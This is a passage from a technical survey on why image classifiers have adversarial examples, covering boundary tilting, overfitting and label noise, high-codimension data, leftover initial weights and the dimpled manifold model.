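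*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their scores follow straight segments joined at kinks. The paper bases its objection on finding more segments in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This does refute the idea that an image and its adversarial example share a single segment. But the number of segments does not show how much the slope changes from one to the next, and the attack only needs the slope to keep roughly the same sign along the way.

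The same reasoning explains why training on noisy images gives little protection. A random change doesn't affect the score on average, so a noisy copy is often no harder to classify than the original. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, they still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits. Training on the attack's own output reduced this error rate to 17.9%.

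### Does the score grow as fast as the change?

Tanay and Griffin object to the step about dimensions. The attacker's shift grows in proportion to n, but so does the score if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the shift would not grow relative to the score.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, raising the number of dimensions from 784 to 40,000. They added slight noise to both versions and trained a linear classifier on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To fool them on 99% of test digits, the change needed an L2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. (Their ε is this L2 length, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues' ε is the largest change to any one value.) Dividing each length by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155, so 51 times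 as many dimensions made almost no difference to how visible the change was.

Both sides can be right, depending on how the weights relate to the pixels. Let a be the typical size of a pixel value, measured from mid-grey. If the signs of the weights match those of the pixels, or match them by some fixed margin more often than not, the terms of w·x reinforce one another and the score grows like n. If the signs are unrelated, most terms cancel and the score grows only like √n. Up to constant factors, and with the threshold at zero, this gives:

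| | Signs aligned | Signs unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original image | amn | am√n |
| Change per value needed to cancel it | a | a/√n |
| L2 length of that change | a√n | a |

The results for the enlarged digits follow the aligned column. The L2 length grew by a factor of 6.7, while √n grew by a factor of 7.1. With unrelated signs, the length would have stayed at 4.6, a change of only 0.023 per pixel at the larger size. This is expected, because enlargement copies each pixel and the classifier can copy the matching weight. The test therefore shows that extra dimensions do no harm when they repeat existing ones. It is weaker evidence about photographs, where higher resolution adds new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks on photographs become easier as resolution rises.

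A second example from Tanay and Griffin shows that a linear classifier in many dimensions can have no adversarial examples. In their images of 100 by 100 pixels, the left half is static and the right half is either entirely black or entirely white. A linear classifier trained on these images learned to give the left half no weight and to weight the right half evenly. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and then people cannot name the class either.

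When the signs are unrelated, however, Goodfellow and colleagues' argument works well. If a is 0.25, each value must change by 0.0045 in a CIFAR-10 image, a little over one brightness step, and by about a sixth of a step in an ImageNet image. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives the same effect for a weight vector that points in a random direction. The product of such a vector with the image is very likely to be small compared with their lengths.

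Deep networks with random weights behave similarly. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proves that for most such networks with steadily narrowing layers, a change of about 1/√n of the input's length, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends the result to convolutional networks, but the distance it guarantees shrinks as the number of channels at each position grows, and a colour photograph has only three. These networks are untrained and have no accuracy to lose, so both theorems concern changed predictions rather than errors.

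A trained classifier falls between the two columns, because it could not be accurate if its weights were unrelated to the images. High dimension makes tiny changes enough to fool it only if its weights are poorly aligned with what separates the classes, and the linearity argument does not explain why they would still be poorly aligned after training.

### Classifiers that look stable

More recent work treats resistance to noise and resistance to attack as separate properties. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) defines the first as the share of random changes that leave a model's output the same. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares how much each raises error in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum. As the dimension grows, the extra error from requiring resistance to most random changes vanishes, while the extra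 error from requiring resistance to the worst change does not. This is again because of the factor of 1/√n. A random change of fixed length moves the prediction less as dimensions are added, but one aligned with the weights moves it just as far as before.

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe a "paradox of apparent stability", in which an accurate classifier withstands random noise but is fooled by small chosen changes. They proved that if an input in n dimensions lies at distance ε from a flat boundary, a change drawn uniformly at random from a ball of radius δ crosses the boundary with probability at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2). In 3,072 dimensions, with δ ten times ε, this bound is about one in ten million.

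They then ran attacks on real networks. For every image on which an attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random changes, each up to ten times as long as the attack's change, and recorded whether any caused an error. Each network for the three smaller datasets separated two classes, and the figures for those datasets are medians over pairs of classes.

| Test images | Input dimension | Fooled by an attack | Of those, also fooled by a random change |
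|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | 1.4% |

Random noise is much worse than the attacks at finding errors, especially on ImageNet, but far better than the theorem allows for a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, 2,000 random changes to a CIFAR-10 image would have at most a 0.02% chance of including an error, but the observed figure was 41%. The attacks may have missed the nearest errors, which would explain part of the gap. A flat boundary at 63% of the distance found would give about 41%. Curvature or other stretches of boundary nearby could also contribute.

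Sutton and colleagues also built a model in which a classifier is accurate and resists random noise, yet nearly every point is close to an error. Each class fills a ball of radius 1 evenly, and the classifier divides the space with a flat boundary halfway between the two centres. Suppose the centres are 0.1 apart in 10,000 dimensions. Nearly all of each ball's volume then lies within a few hundredths of any flat cut through its centre, so the paper's bounds give an error rate below 2 in a million. In two dimensions, the same balls would overlap almost completely. All but about 2 in a million points also lie within 0.1 of the boundary in the 10,000-dimensional case, but a random change of up to that length causes an error at most about 3 times in 100,000.

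Random noise rarely causes errors because a small gap separates the data from the boundary. The paper shows this by replacing the balls with two half-balls whose flat faces touch, so that no gap separates the classes. Most points then lie about 1/√n from the boundary, and a random change of fixed length moves them towards or away from it by an amount also proportional to 1/√n. Both distances shrink at the same rate as dimensions are added, so noise keeps causing errors. A random change half as long as the radius flips about 15% of labels, however many dimensions there are. When the half-balls are moved a fixed distance apart, the chance of a flip falls exponentially with the dimension, but an attacker still needs only a slightly longer change than before.

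## How a linear boundary tilts towards the data

Tanay and Griffin used their half-static images to show that a linear classifier need not have adversarial examples. They concluded that small changes can fool one only if its flat boundary tilts until it runs alongside the data, instead of cutting squarely between the classes.

The classifier in that experiment was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for finding a linear boundary, trained on 5,000 pictures of each class. If an attacker moves a picture with a black half straight through the SVM's boundary and equally far beyond it, the black half turns white and the static doesn't change. The result is an ordinary member of the other class, so it isn't an adversarial example.

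### Mirror images and the deviation angle

Tanay and Griffin turned this observation into a test. A linear classifier has a weight vector c, scaled here to length 1, and an offset c₀. Its score for an image x is c·x + c₀, which equals the distance from x to the boundary, with a minus sign on one side. The mirror image of x is the point directly opposite, equally far beyond the boundary:

m(x) = x − 2(c·x + c₀)c.

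The classifier gives the mirror image m(x) the opposite label to x, with the same confidence. For two classes of images I and J, Tanay and Griffin count the classifier as free of adversarial examples only if reflecting every image in I gives exactly the images in J.

At most one flat boundary can pass this test. If mirroring across the boundary turns I into J, it must also turn i, the average image of I, into j, the average image of J. Only the boundary that crosses the line from i to j at its midpoint and at right angles does that. This is the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. Even this classifier usually fails the test on real images, because mirroring an image of a 3 across the boundary rarely produces a convincing 7.

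Tanay and Griffin therefore needed a measure of how badly a classifier fails. If m(i) is close to i, a tiny change to a typical image is enough to produce a confident error. If m(i) is close to j, the attacker has to turn one typical image into another. They define adversarial strength as

s = arctan( |j − m(i)| / |i − m(i)| ),

an angle that runs from 0 degrees, when the mirror image lands on j, to 90 degrees, as it approaches i.

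This angle equals the deviation angle δ between the weight vector and the line from i to j. Suppose the boundary passes through the midpoint of that line, which is a distance u from each average.

1. The distance from i to the boundary is u cos δ, so i and m(i) are 2u cos δ apart.
2. Mirroring keeps distances to points on the boundary the same, so m(i) is also at distance u from the midpoint. The points i, m(i) and j therefore lie on a circle whose diameter is the line from i to j.
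3. By Thales's theorem, the triangle with these corners has a right angle at m(i). Its longest side is 2u and one of the others is 2u cos δ, so by Pythagoras's theorem m(i) and j are 2u sin δ apart.
4. The ratio in the definition is sin δ / cos δ, or tan δ, so s = δ.

This result does not depend on the number of dimensions. Tanay and Griffin (2018) derived an even simpler version in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*. When the classes have equally many training images, the average distance from those images to the boundary is ½|j − i| cos δ, with distances for misclassified images counted as negative. A deviation angle δ of 60 degrees halves this distance, and one of 85 degrees divides it by about 11.

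A boundary can also come close to one class by sliding towards it. If its distance from the midpoint is ru, the strength for the nearer class is arctan(√(sin²δ + r²) / (cos δ − r)). With no tilt and r = 0.9, the strength is 84 degrees. But a boundary that slides into a class soon misclassifies many of its images, while tilting may add hardly any errors.

### Why tilting costs so little accuracy

Let b be the direction from i to j, and let z be a low-variance direction perpendicular to b. Tilting the boundary by an angle θ towards z changes the weight vector from b to cos θ b + sin θ z. Each image's new score is cos θ times its position along b, plus sin θ times its position along z.

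If positions are measured from the centre of the data and the images do not vary along z, the second part is zero for every image. Every score is then multiplied by cos θ. No score changes sign, so no image changes class, however close θ comes to 90 degrees. But each image's distance to the boundary shrinks by the same factor.

If the images vary slightly along z, a few of them do change class. Tanay and Griffin calculated how many when all the images together form a bell curve centred on the boundary, with variance v along the original weight vector and v_z along z. As the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂, the share that changes class is

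(1/π) [ arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v) tan θ₁) ].

The formula is easiest to understand when the two variances are equal. The images then spread evenly in all directions around the centre, and a boundary that turns by an angle θ sweeps over a share θ/π of them. Making the variances unequal compresses this distribution along z, which multiplies the tangent of each tilt by √(v_z/v).

With v = 1 and v_z = 0.000001, a tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the class of only 0.2% of the images but brings most images about six times closer to the boundary. This is a harsh test, because the images follow a single bell curve centred on the boundary and so are densest where a tilt can change their class.

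To see how a tilt affects the error rate, suppose two separate classes have averages at +1 and −1 along b, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 along b and 0.01 along z. After a tilt of θ, each average is a distance of cos θ from the boundary, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of √(0.3² cos²θ + 0.01² sin²θ).

| Tilt | Distance from class average to boundary | Standard deviation of scores | Error rate |
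|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.3 | 0.04% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.04% |
| 85° | 0.087 | 0.028 | 0.09% |
| 88° | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.8% |
| 89° | 0.017 | 0.011 | 6.1% |

A tilt of 85 degrees brings the boundary about 11 times closer to the class averages, yet causes only about five more errors in 10,000 test images. If the boundary moved to within 0.087 of one class's average without tilting, it would misclassify 39% of that class.

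The last two rows show the limit, where the boundary is so nearly parallel to the line between the averages that the small variation along z carries images across it. Tanay and Griffin point out that an accurate classifier must normally keep the average image more than one standard deviation from the boundary, measured along the weight vector. So the thinner the data are in some direction, the closer an accurate boundary can come to the average image.

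This works for any initial linear classifier, because tilting it far enough along z moves its deviation angle towards 90 degrees. Tanay and Griffin still had to explain why training would produce a tilted boundary, since a boundary that can tilt with little loss of accuracy will not necessarily do so.

### Fitting the last few images

They attribute the tilt to overfitting, in which a classifier learns chance patterns in its training set. Suppose, in the example above, that one training image has the label of the class at +1 but sits at −0.5, on the wrong side. By chance it also sits at 0.03 along z, three standard deviations from the centre. A tilted boundary classifies this image to match its label once 0.03 sin θ exceeds 0.5 cos θ, which requires a tilt of about 86.6 degrees.

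That tilt brings the boundary 17 times closer to the class averages but raises the error rate to only 0.18%. Sliding the boundary past the odd image would misclassify about 5% of the other class. Tilting along the low-variance direction fits the image with fewer errors because the other images hardly vary in that direction. Real images have hundreds or thousands of such directions, and training can combine them to fit many odd images at once.

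How far training goes depends on regularisation, here a penalty on the length of the weight vector w. An SVM's loss for a training image is max(0, 1 − |w|d), where d is the image's distance from the boundary, negative if the image is on the wrong side. Only images with d below 1/|w| add to the loss.

- A strong penalty keeps |w| small, so 1/|w| is large and every image adds to the loss. The loss is then lowest when the average distance is greatest, which by the cosine formula means no tilt.
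- A weak penalty lets |w| grow until almost only the misclassified images add to the loss. Training can then reduce it only by fitting those images, even if the boundary ends up close to all the others.

Logistic regression, another common linear method, behaves the same way at both extremes.

To test this, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-static images in each class with pure static. A classifier can only guess the class of pure static, so the lowest possible error rate on new images is 2.5%. With a suitable penalty, the SVM's deviation angle was about 2.9 degrees, and it got 2.2% of the training images wrong. Without a penalty, it classified all 10,000 training images correctly, including the pure static, but its deviation angle was about 87 degrees.

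By the cosine formula, that tilt cuts the average distance to the boundary from about 34 to about 1.6, which is roughly four brightness steps per pixel. The changes that fooled this SVM were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks on photographs. An SVM without a penalty finds the boundary with the greatest possible distance to the nearest training image. When some training images are pure static, maximizing that distance eliminates nearly all of the average distance.

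They then trained SVMs to separate handwritten 3s from 7s at seven penalty settings. As the penalty weakened, the deviation angle rose from 4 to 83 degrees, which made the average distance to the boundary about eight times smaller. The test error was lowest at the middle setting. At the three weakest settings, it rose while the training error approached zero, the usual sign of overfitting.

The weights changed as the explanation predicts. With the strongest penalty, they looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, or the reverse. As the penalty weakened, they leaned first towards directions in which the digits vary a lot, then towards directions in which the digits vary little, at which point the weights looked like noise. At the most accurate setting, the weight in each group of directions was roughly proportional to how much the digits vary there.

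None of the SVMs put weight on directions in which the digits do not vary, because those directions cannot help fit the data. Overfitting therefore cannot explain a tilt along those directions. However, *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, can also produce an accurate but fragile classifier when the data fill only some of the dimensions.

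### A proof that noise is enough

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves a version of the overfitting account for linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The training labels contain random noise, and each example has more input values than there are examples, so many weight vectors fit every label exactly. The model uses the shortest one. If the data have enough low-variance directions, the model's ordinary error shrinks to zero as the training set grows, but its error under attack grows without limit, however small a change the attacker is allowed to make.

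A rough calculation shows how both can happen. Let N be the number of training examples, σ² the variance of the noise and T the total variance of the low-variance directions. Within those directions, each training input has a squared length of about T, and the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. Adding a multiple of one example's input to the weights can therefore reproduce the noise in that example's label while hardly affecting the predictions for the others. The additions for all N labels have a combined squared length of about Nσ²/T.

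A new input is also nearly at right angles to all of these additions, so they barely change its prediction. But an attacker can move the input in the direction of their sum. With 10,000 examples, σ = 0.1 and T = 1, the added weights have length 10, so a change of length 0.1 can move the prediction by 1, ten times the typical noise in a label.

The proof also shows that exact fitting does no harm when there is no noise, even in very many dimensions, because the shortest weight vector that fits the data is then never longer than the true one. Hao and Zhang extended the result to very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training, which are mathematically close to linear models.

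Penalties do not fully solve the problem in their model. When both the variances and the true weights fall off slowly enough from one direction to the next, any penalty strong enough to limit the error under attack makes the ordinary error shrink much more slowly as data is added than it would without a penalty. The ordinary error may still be tiny with plenty of data, so this does not contradict the digit experiment, where a moderate penalty gave the best test score.

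Fitting noisy labels is not always harmful, though. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarial training can produce linear classifiers that fit noisy labels and still have close to the lowest possible error, both with and without an attack. The result holds for changes of moderate size, and Hao and Zhang note that it also depends on a low level of noise.

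### Three types of adversarial example

Tanay and Griffin sorted the adversarial examples of linear classifiers into three types, according to what a classifier would have to give up to avoid them. They separate the types using what they call the label boundary, which has the smallest deviation angle of all the linear boundaries with the lowest possible error rate.

| Type | Deviation angle | Effect of tilting less | 3s against 7s |
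|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero | None possible | Strongest penalty |
| 1 | Up to that of the label boundary | Some accuracy lost, if the classifier is as good as its tilt allows | Next three settings |
| 2 | Beyond that of the label boundary | No accuracy lost | Three weakest penalties |

Types 0 and 1 exist because a flat boundary is too simple for the problem, and the changes that exploit them are recognisably related to the classes. Tanay and Griffin attribute type 2 to overfitting, and proper regularisation should remove it.

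One of their experiments fits this scheme poorly. Before training an SVM on the digits, they rescaled the data in one of two standard ways, giving equal variance either to every pixel or to every principal direction of the data (whitening). Test error fell slightly, to 1.2% and 1.5%, but the deviation angles rose to 0.95 and 1.00 of a right angle. After whitening, a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ could alter the label, so even random noise would have done it.

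Rescaling magnifies the low-variance directions, so a small weight on the rescaled data is equivalent to a very large weight on the original pixels, which the penalty no longer discourages. Tanay and Griffin call the resulting adversarial examples type 2. But an example is type 2 only if some less tilted classifier is at least as accurate, and these SVMs were more accurate than the less tilted ones trained on raw pixels. A less tilted classifier that is as accurate may exist, but the experiment did not produce one. A strong tilt can therefore occur without the rise in test error that normally reveals overfitting.

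### Models tilted on purpose

The digit experiment could not isolate the effect of the tilt, because the penalty and accuracy changed with it. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) changed the tilt alone, by making trained models more sensitive to directions in which the training images hardly vary.

Tilting a linear classifier of 3s and 7s left its error rate at 2.0%, however far it was tilted, while the changes needed to fool it shrank. Tilting a four-layer network that reads house numbers in street photographs had a similar effect. Its accuracy was 92.0% before and after, but the median L2 length of the changes that fooled it fell from 1.5 to 0.067, which is about a third of a brightness step per colour value.

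This is strong evidence that tilting can cause adversarial examples by itself, and that it may not show up in test accuracy. It does not show that ordinary training tilts networks in the same way. Ordinary training had used only a small part of the available freedom to tilt the house-number network. Before the researchers altered that network, the changes needed to fool it were about 22 times as long, and some of the changed images looked like the digit the attacker wanted.

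Another experiment suggests that training uses low-variance directions when they help fit the labels. Tanay and colleagues trained convolutional networks on images, some of which contained a signal in these directions that was too faint for people to see and was associated with a particular label. The networks learned to respond to the signal but still averaged 94.9% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for a network trained normally.

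### Is the nearest-centroid boundary the right reference?

The deviation angle measures tilt from the nearest-centroid boundary, as if that boundary were the safest. The safest boundary can be calculated when each class follows a bell curve of the same shape. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved for this case that the best classifier against an attacker with a fixed budget is linear. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, gave a simpler form of the result.

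Let the class averages be μ and −μ, and let the matrix Σ record the variances within each class. For changes of L2 length up to ε, the best weight vector works out to be proportional to

(Σ + κI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and κ is a number that grows with ε. When ε = 0, κ is also 0, and the formula gives Fisher's rule, the most accurate classifier without an attacker. Fisher's rule divides the difference between the classes in each principal direction by the variance there, so it relies heavily on low-variance directions if the classes differ in them at all. As ε approaches the distance from an average to the midpoint, κ grows without limit, and the best classifier approaches nearest-centroid.

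To see the difference, take the earlier example and move the averages to +0.02 and −0.02 along z, two standard deviations from the centre.

| Classifier | Deviation angle | Error without attack | Error under changes of up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (Fisher's rule) | 86° | 0.005% | 9.5% |
| Best against changes of up to 0.05 | 22° | 0.04% | 0.074% |
| Nearest-centroid | 0° | 0.04% | 0.077% |

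Nearest-centroid is very nearly the best defence, so it is a sensible reference here. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) likewise finds that, for normally distributed data, training against an attacker turns the classifier towards the line joining the class averages.

The first row is harder to reconcile with the overfitting account. Fisher's rule uses the true averages and variances, so it cannot overfit, yet its boundary is 13 times closer to the averages than the nearest-centroid boundary is. It tilts because the low-variance direction carries real information about the class. Whether the same is true of trained networks is a separate empirical question.

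Accuracy does not always require such a tilt. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) studies classes whose many input values are generated from a few hidden features. As the number of input values grows relative to the number of features, the most accurate classifier also becomes the most robust to attack. This requires every hidden feature to have a large enough effect on the input, which rules out faint but informative directions like z in the example.

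The reference also depends on the norm. An attacker with an L∞ budget can erase every difference between the averages that is smaller than the budget, so Bhagoji and colleagues' best classifier ignores those differences. Dan and colleagues compare two problems in d dimensions, both with a variance of 1 in every direction and averages at distance 6 from the midpoint. In the first, the classes differ by the same small amount in every value, and in the second they differ in only one value. Nearest-centroid is the most accurate classifier for both, with a deviation angle of zero and an error rate of about one in a billion. If the attacker can shift each value by 6/√d, no classifier can do better than guessing on the first problem, but the attack hardly matters on the second when d is large. A deviation angle of zero therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to L∞ attacks.

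Even for L2 attacks, the angle does not specify the boundary's position. Tanay and Griffin note that the average distance ½|j − i| cos δ does not depend on the offset, because the distances of misclassified images count as negative. A boundary parallel to the nearest-centroid one but beyond all the images would have the same average distance and would mislabel half of them. Tanay and Griffin observed a mild form of this when they separated 1s from 8s with an extremely strong penalty, which gave an untilted but badly placed boundary.

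### From flat boundaries to deep networks

Tanay and Griffin suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also type 2, the result of overfitting and some non-linear version of tilting. Their main evidence was that the changes fooling deep networks are faint and noisy, like those that fooled their overfitted SVMs. This is weak evidence, since other mechanisms could also produce noisy patterns.

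Around any given image, many networks behave exactly like a linear classifier whose weight vector is the gradient of the score at that image. The distance to the boundary is then roughly the score divided by the gradient's length. Penalizing the network's weights tends to shorten the gradient at every image, so it should push the boundary away from the data, as it does for an SVM.

Tanay and Griffin tested this on all ten MNIST digits by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, once with a weak penalty and once with a penalty a thousand times stronger. The network with the stronger penalty was slightly more accurate, with a test error of 1.2% against 1.6%. The changes needed to fool it were larger and made more sense to human observers. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a different weight penalty on another digit network and found that it either stopped the network from learning properly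 or gave no benefit. Tanay and Griffin report that their penalty seems to help less as networks become more non-linear.

*How benign is benign overfitting?*, by Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), tests the role of noise more directly. They found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and showed that networks trained to fit every label become more vulnerable as the share of wrong labels rises. Adversarially trained networks left some mislabelled training images unfitted, as the overfitting account predicts. But removing the wrong labels was not enough to make ordinary networks robust, so fitting them can be only part of the cause.

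Sanyal and colleagues also proved a result about label noise that does not require a flat boundary. Suppose the data form 100 equally common clusters, each with radius ρ and a single class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training images, there is at least a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. Any classifier that fits all the labels then has an error within 2ρ of every image. For photographs, 2ρ is likely to be much larger than an adversarial change, because two pictures of the same kind of object usually differ by far more than faint noise.

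Tilting would explain how a few odd images could affect all the others. A flat boundary cannot bend, so when it tilts to fit one training image, it comes closer to every image. A deep network's boundary can bend, so it could fit a mislabelled image locally and stay far from the rest.

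## How curved boundaries bend around low-dimensional data

In principle, a deep network could learn a boundary that bends with the data and stays midway between the classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call this surface the decision axis. It is as far from the data as any boundary can be, and it consists of the points that are equally close to two or more class manifolds and farther from all the others.

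Such a boundary may need many bends. Many networks have boundaries made of flat pieces, which in two dimensions are straight segments. Three segments can separate a circle of radius 1 from a circle of radius 3 around it. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, a boundary that stays at least 0.9 from both circles needs at least eight segments, and one that stays 0.99 away needs at least 23. For spheres, the number of flat pieces needed to stay close to the surface midway between them grows exponentially with the dimension.

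Ordinary training doesn't ask for any of this, because it constrains the boundary only at the training images.

### Covering the data and covering its surroundings

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated how much more training data it takes to cover the region around a manifold than the manifold itself. Suppose the images of one class fill a flat square with sides of length 20 in a space of d dimensions, and an idealised form of adversarial training makes the classifier right at every point within distance 1 of a training image. A grid of 225 training images then makes the classifier right on essentially the whole square.

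The tube of radius 1 around the square needs far more, for the following reasons.

1. At each point of the square, d − 2 independent directions lead off it. A ball with that many dimensions has nearly all its volume close to its surface, so a typical point of the tube is about 1 − 1/(d − 2) away from the square.
2. By Pythagoras's theorem, a training image is within distance 1 of that point only if it lies within about √(2/(d − 2)) of the spot directly beneath it. In 3,072 dimensions, that is 0.026.
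3. Each training image therefore covers most of the tube only above a tiny patch of the square. Dividing the square's area by the area of a patch gives nearly 200,000 images.

For a flat k-dimensional piece of data with sides of length s, they proved that at least about ((d − k)/2π)^(k/2) × s^k images are needed. The number needed to cover the data alone does not depend on d.

This result concerns a classifier that can give any label to points outside the balls around its training images. A nearest-neighbour classifier instead gives every point the label of the closest training image. For two parallel flat pieces of data, a classifier that is right only inside the balls can need 2^(k/2) times as many training images as a nearest-neighbour classifier to be equally robust, or about a thousand times as many when k is 20.

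Their experiments used two such squares, a distance of 2 apart, with 450 training points in all. Networks trained against changes of length 1 still made errors under smaller changes, and they made more as the codimension rose. Using 6,498 training points helped, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450. That classifier made no errors at any codimension tested, so high codimension leaves a lot of room for errors but doesn't make them unavoidable.

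Nearest-neighbour classification does not protect against all adversarial attacks. On MNIST, it withstood attacks designed for neural networks, but an attack designed for it succeeded. The altered digits began to look like the attacker's target class.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained ordinary networks to separate the two circles, with 1,000 points on each. The networks became steadily easier to fool as the researchers added empty dimensions, in which the data never varied. The data were the same each time, so the networks must have responded to the added dimensions.

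### Weights that training never changes

Each unit in a network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight vector w, and training adjusts w by adding or subtracting multiples of the training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a flat subspace, every adjustment lies in it too, so the part of w perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. That part has no effect on the training data, because its product with every training input is zero, but it affects the network's output once an attacker moves an input out of the subspace.

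This differs from the linear SVMs of Tanay and Griffin, which put no weight on directions in which the data do not vary. A network starts with random weights in those directions, and training on the data does not remove them.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* for a network with m hidden units. A unit with weights w outputs w·x for input x if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by a fixed weight of 1/√m or −1/√m and adds the results to get N(x), whose sign gives the class. The input space has d dimensions, ℓ of which are perpendicular to the data. The hidden units' starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d.

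Suppose k units are active at an input, meaning they pass on a positive value. The perpendicular part of the output's slope is then a sum of k random vectors, each of which has a squared length of about ℓ/d before it is multiplied by ±1/√m, so the sum has a squared length of about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues proved that the squared length is at least half this value with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and nearly all dimensions are perpendicular to the data, this bound gives a slope of at least about 0.5, however long training lasts.

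A steep slope does not guarantee an error nearby, because the slope can change along the way. They therefore constructed a change that must work. For an input with a positive output, it adds up the perpendicular parts of the weight vectors of all units with negative output weights, and subtracts those of all units with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this raises the input to every negative unit and lowers the input to every positive one. With high probability, a change in this direction reverses the sign of the output, and its length is at most

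8√2 × N(x) × (m/k′) × √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active negative units. For an input with a negative output, the signs are reversed. The same line through the input therefore leads to an error from every point of the subspace, and only the distance differs.

The theorem is more informative about very high dimensions than about networks in use. Melamed and colleagues argue that training effectively stops once the least confident outputs reach about log²d. An input with values around 1 has length √d, which grows much faster, so for those inputs the change shrinks toward zero relative to the input as d grows. But if k′ is a quarter of m, the guaranteed length is about 45 times the output, while an input with 3,072 values around 1 is only 55 long. The proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows no more than eight hidden units for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images.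 Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and the slope suggests that the true distance to an error is much shorter than the guarantee.

Their account also suggests two remedies. The first is to use smaller starting weights, because the perpendicular slope is proportional to their size. If their standard deviation is 1/(√2d) instead of 1/√d, the slope is at most 1/√d, and an attacker would need a change about as long as the input. The second is L2 regularisation, a weight penalty like the one in the SVMs, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training on the data never increases the perpendicular weights, so after T steps with step size η and penalty λ they have shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 80,000 steps make them about 55 times smaller.

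Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network, using points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They attacked 200 points from each dataset. The smaller weights moved the boundary farther from the points in directions perpendicular to the data subspace and made unrestricted attacks harder, but hardly affected attacks within the subspace.

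Real images fit the assumption of low-dimensional data only roughly. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The other 5% is spread over 2,856 directions, so training does change the weights in those directions, though only weakly. If leftover starting weights were the main cause of adversarial examples, a moderate weight penalty should remove most of these examples, but the experiments on digit networks described earlier gave mixed results.

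The argument does not apply to a curved manifold, because a direction that leads off the data at one image may run along the data at another, so training can change all the weights. Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case as an open problem.

### The dimpled manifold model

Two years earlier, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, had proposed a model of the curved case. In their example, clusters of red and blue points are arranged like the squares of a chessboard on a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube. When they trained a network on such data, its decision boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, instead of forming the obvious vertical walls between clusters. They call these shallow bends dimples.

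Shamir and colleagues compare the decision boundary to a thin sheet of metal that training hammers into shape. The boundary starts in a random position, perhaps well above the data. Training pushes it towards clusters that are on the wrong side and does not move it where clusters are already on the right side, so most of the pushes bring it closer to the data. They call this the clinging phase. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, the boundary bends around individual clusters until each is on its correct side.

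Shallow dimples are enough because the network's score changes steeply as an image moves off the sheet, so the network can confidently classify even an image very close to the boundary. The same steepness lets an attacker reverse the answer by moving the image a tiny distance straight up or down. This doesn't bring the image closer to real images of the other class, so the change looks like noise rather than a feature of that class.

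Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units on two low-dimensional datasets, one of points along a line in two dimensions and one of points on a flat sheet in three. Each training run lasted 200 passes through the data. In both runs, the boundary approached the data within the first few passes and formed dimples later.

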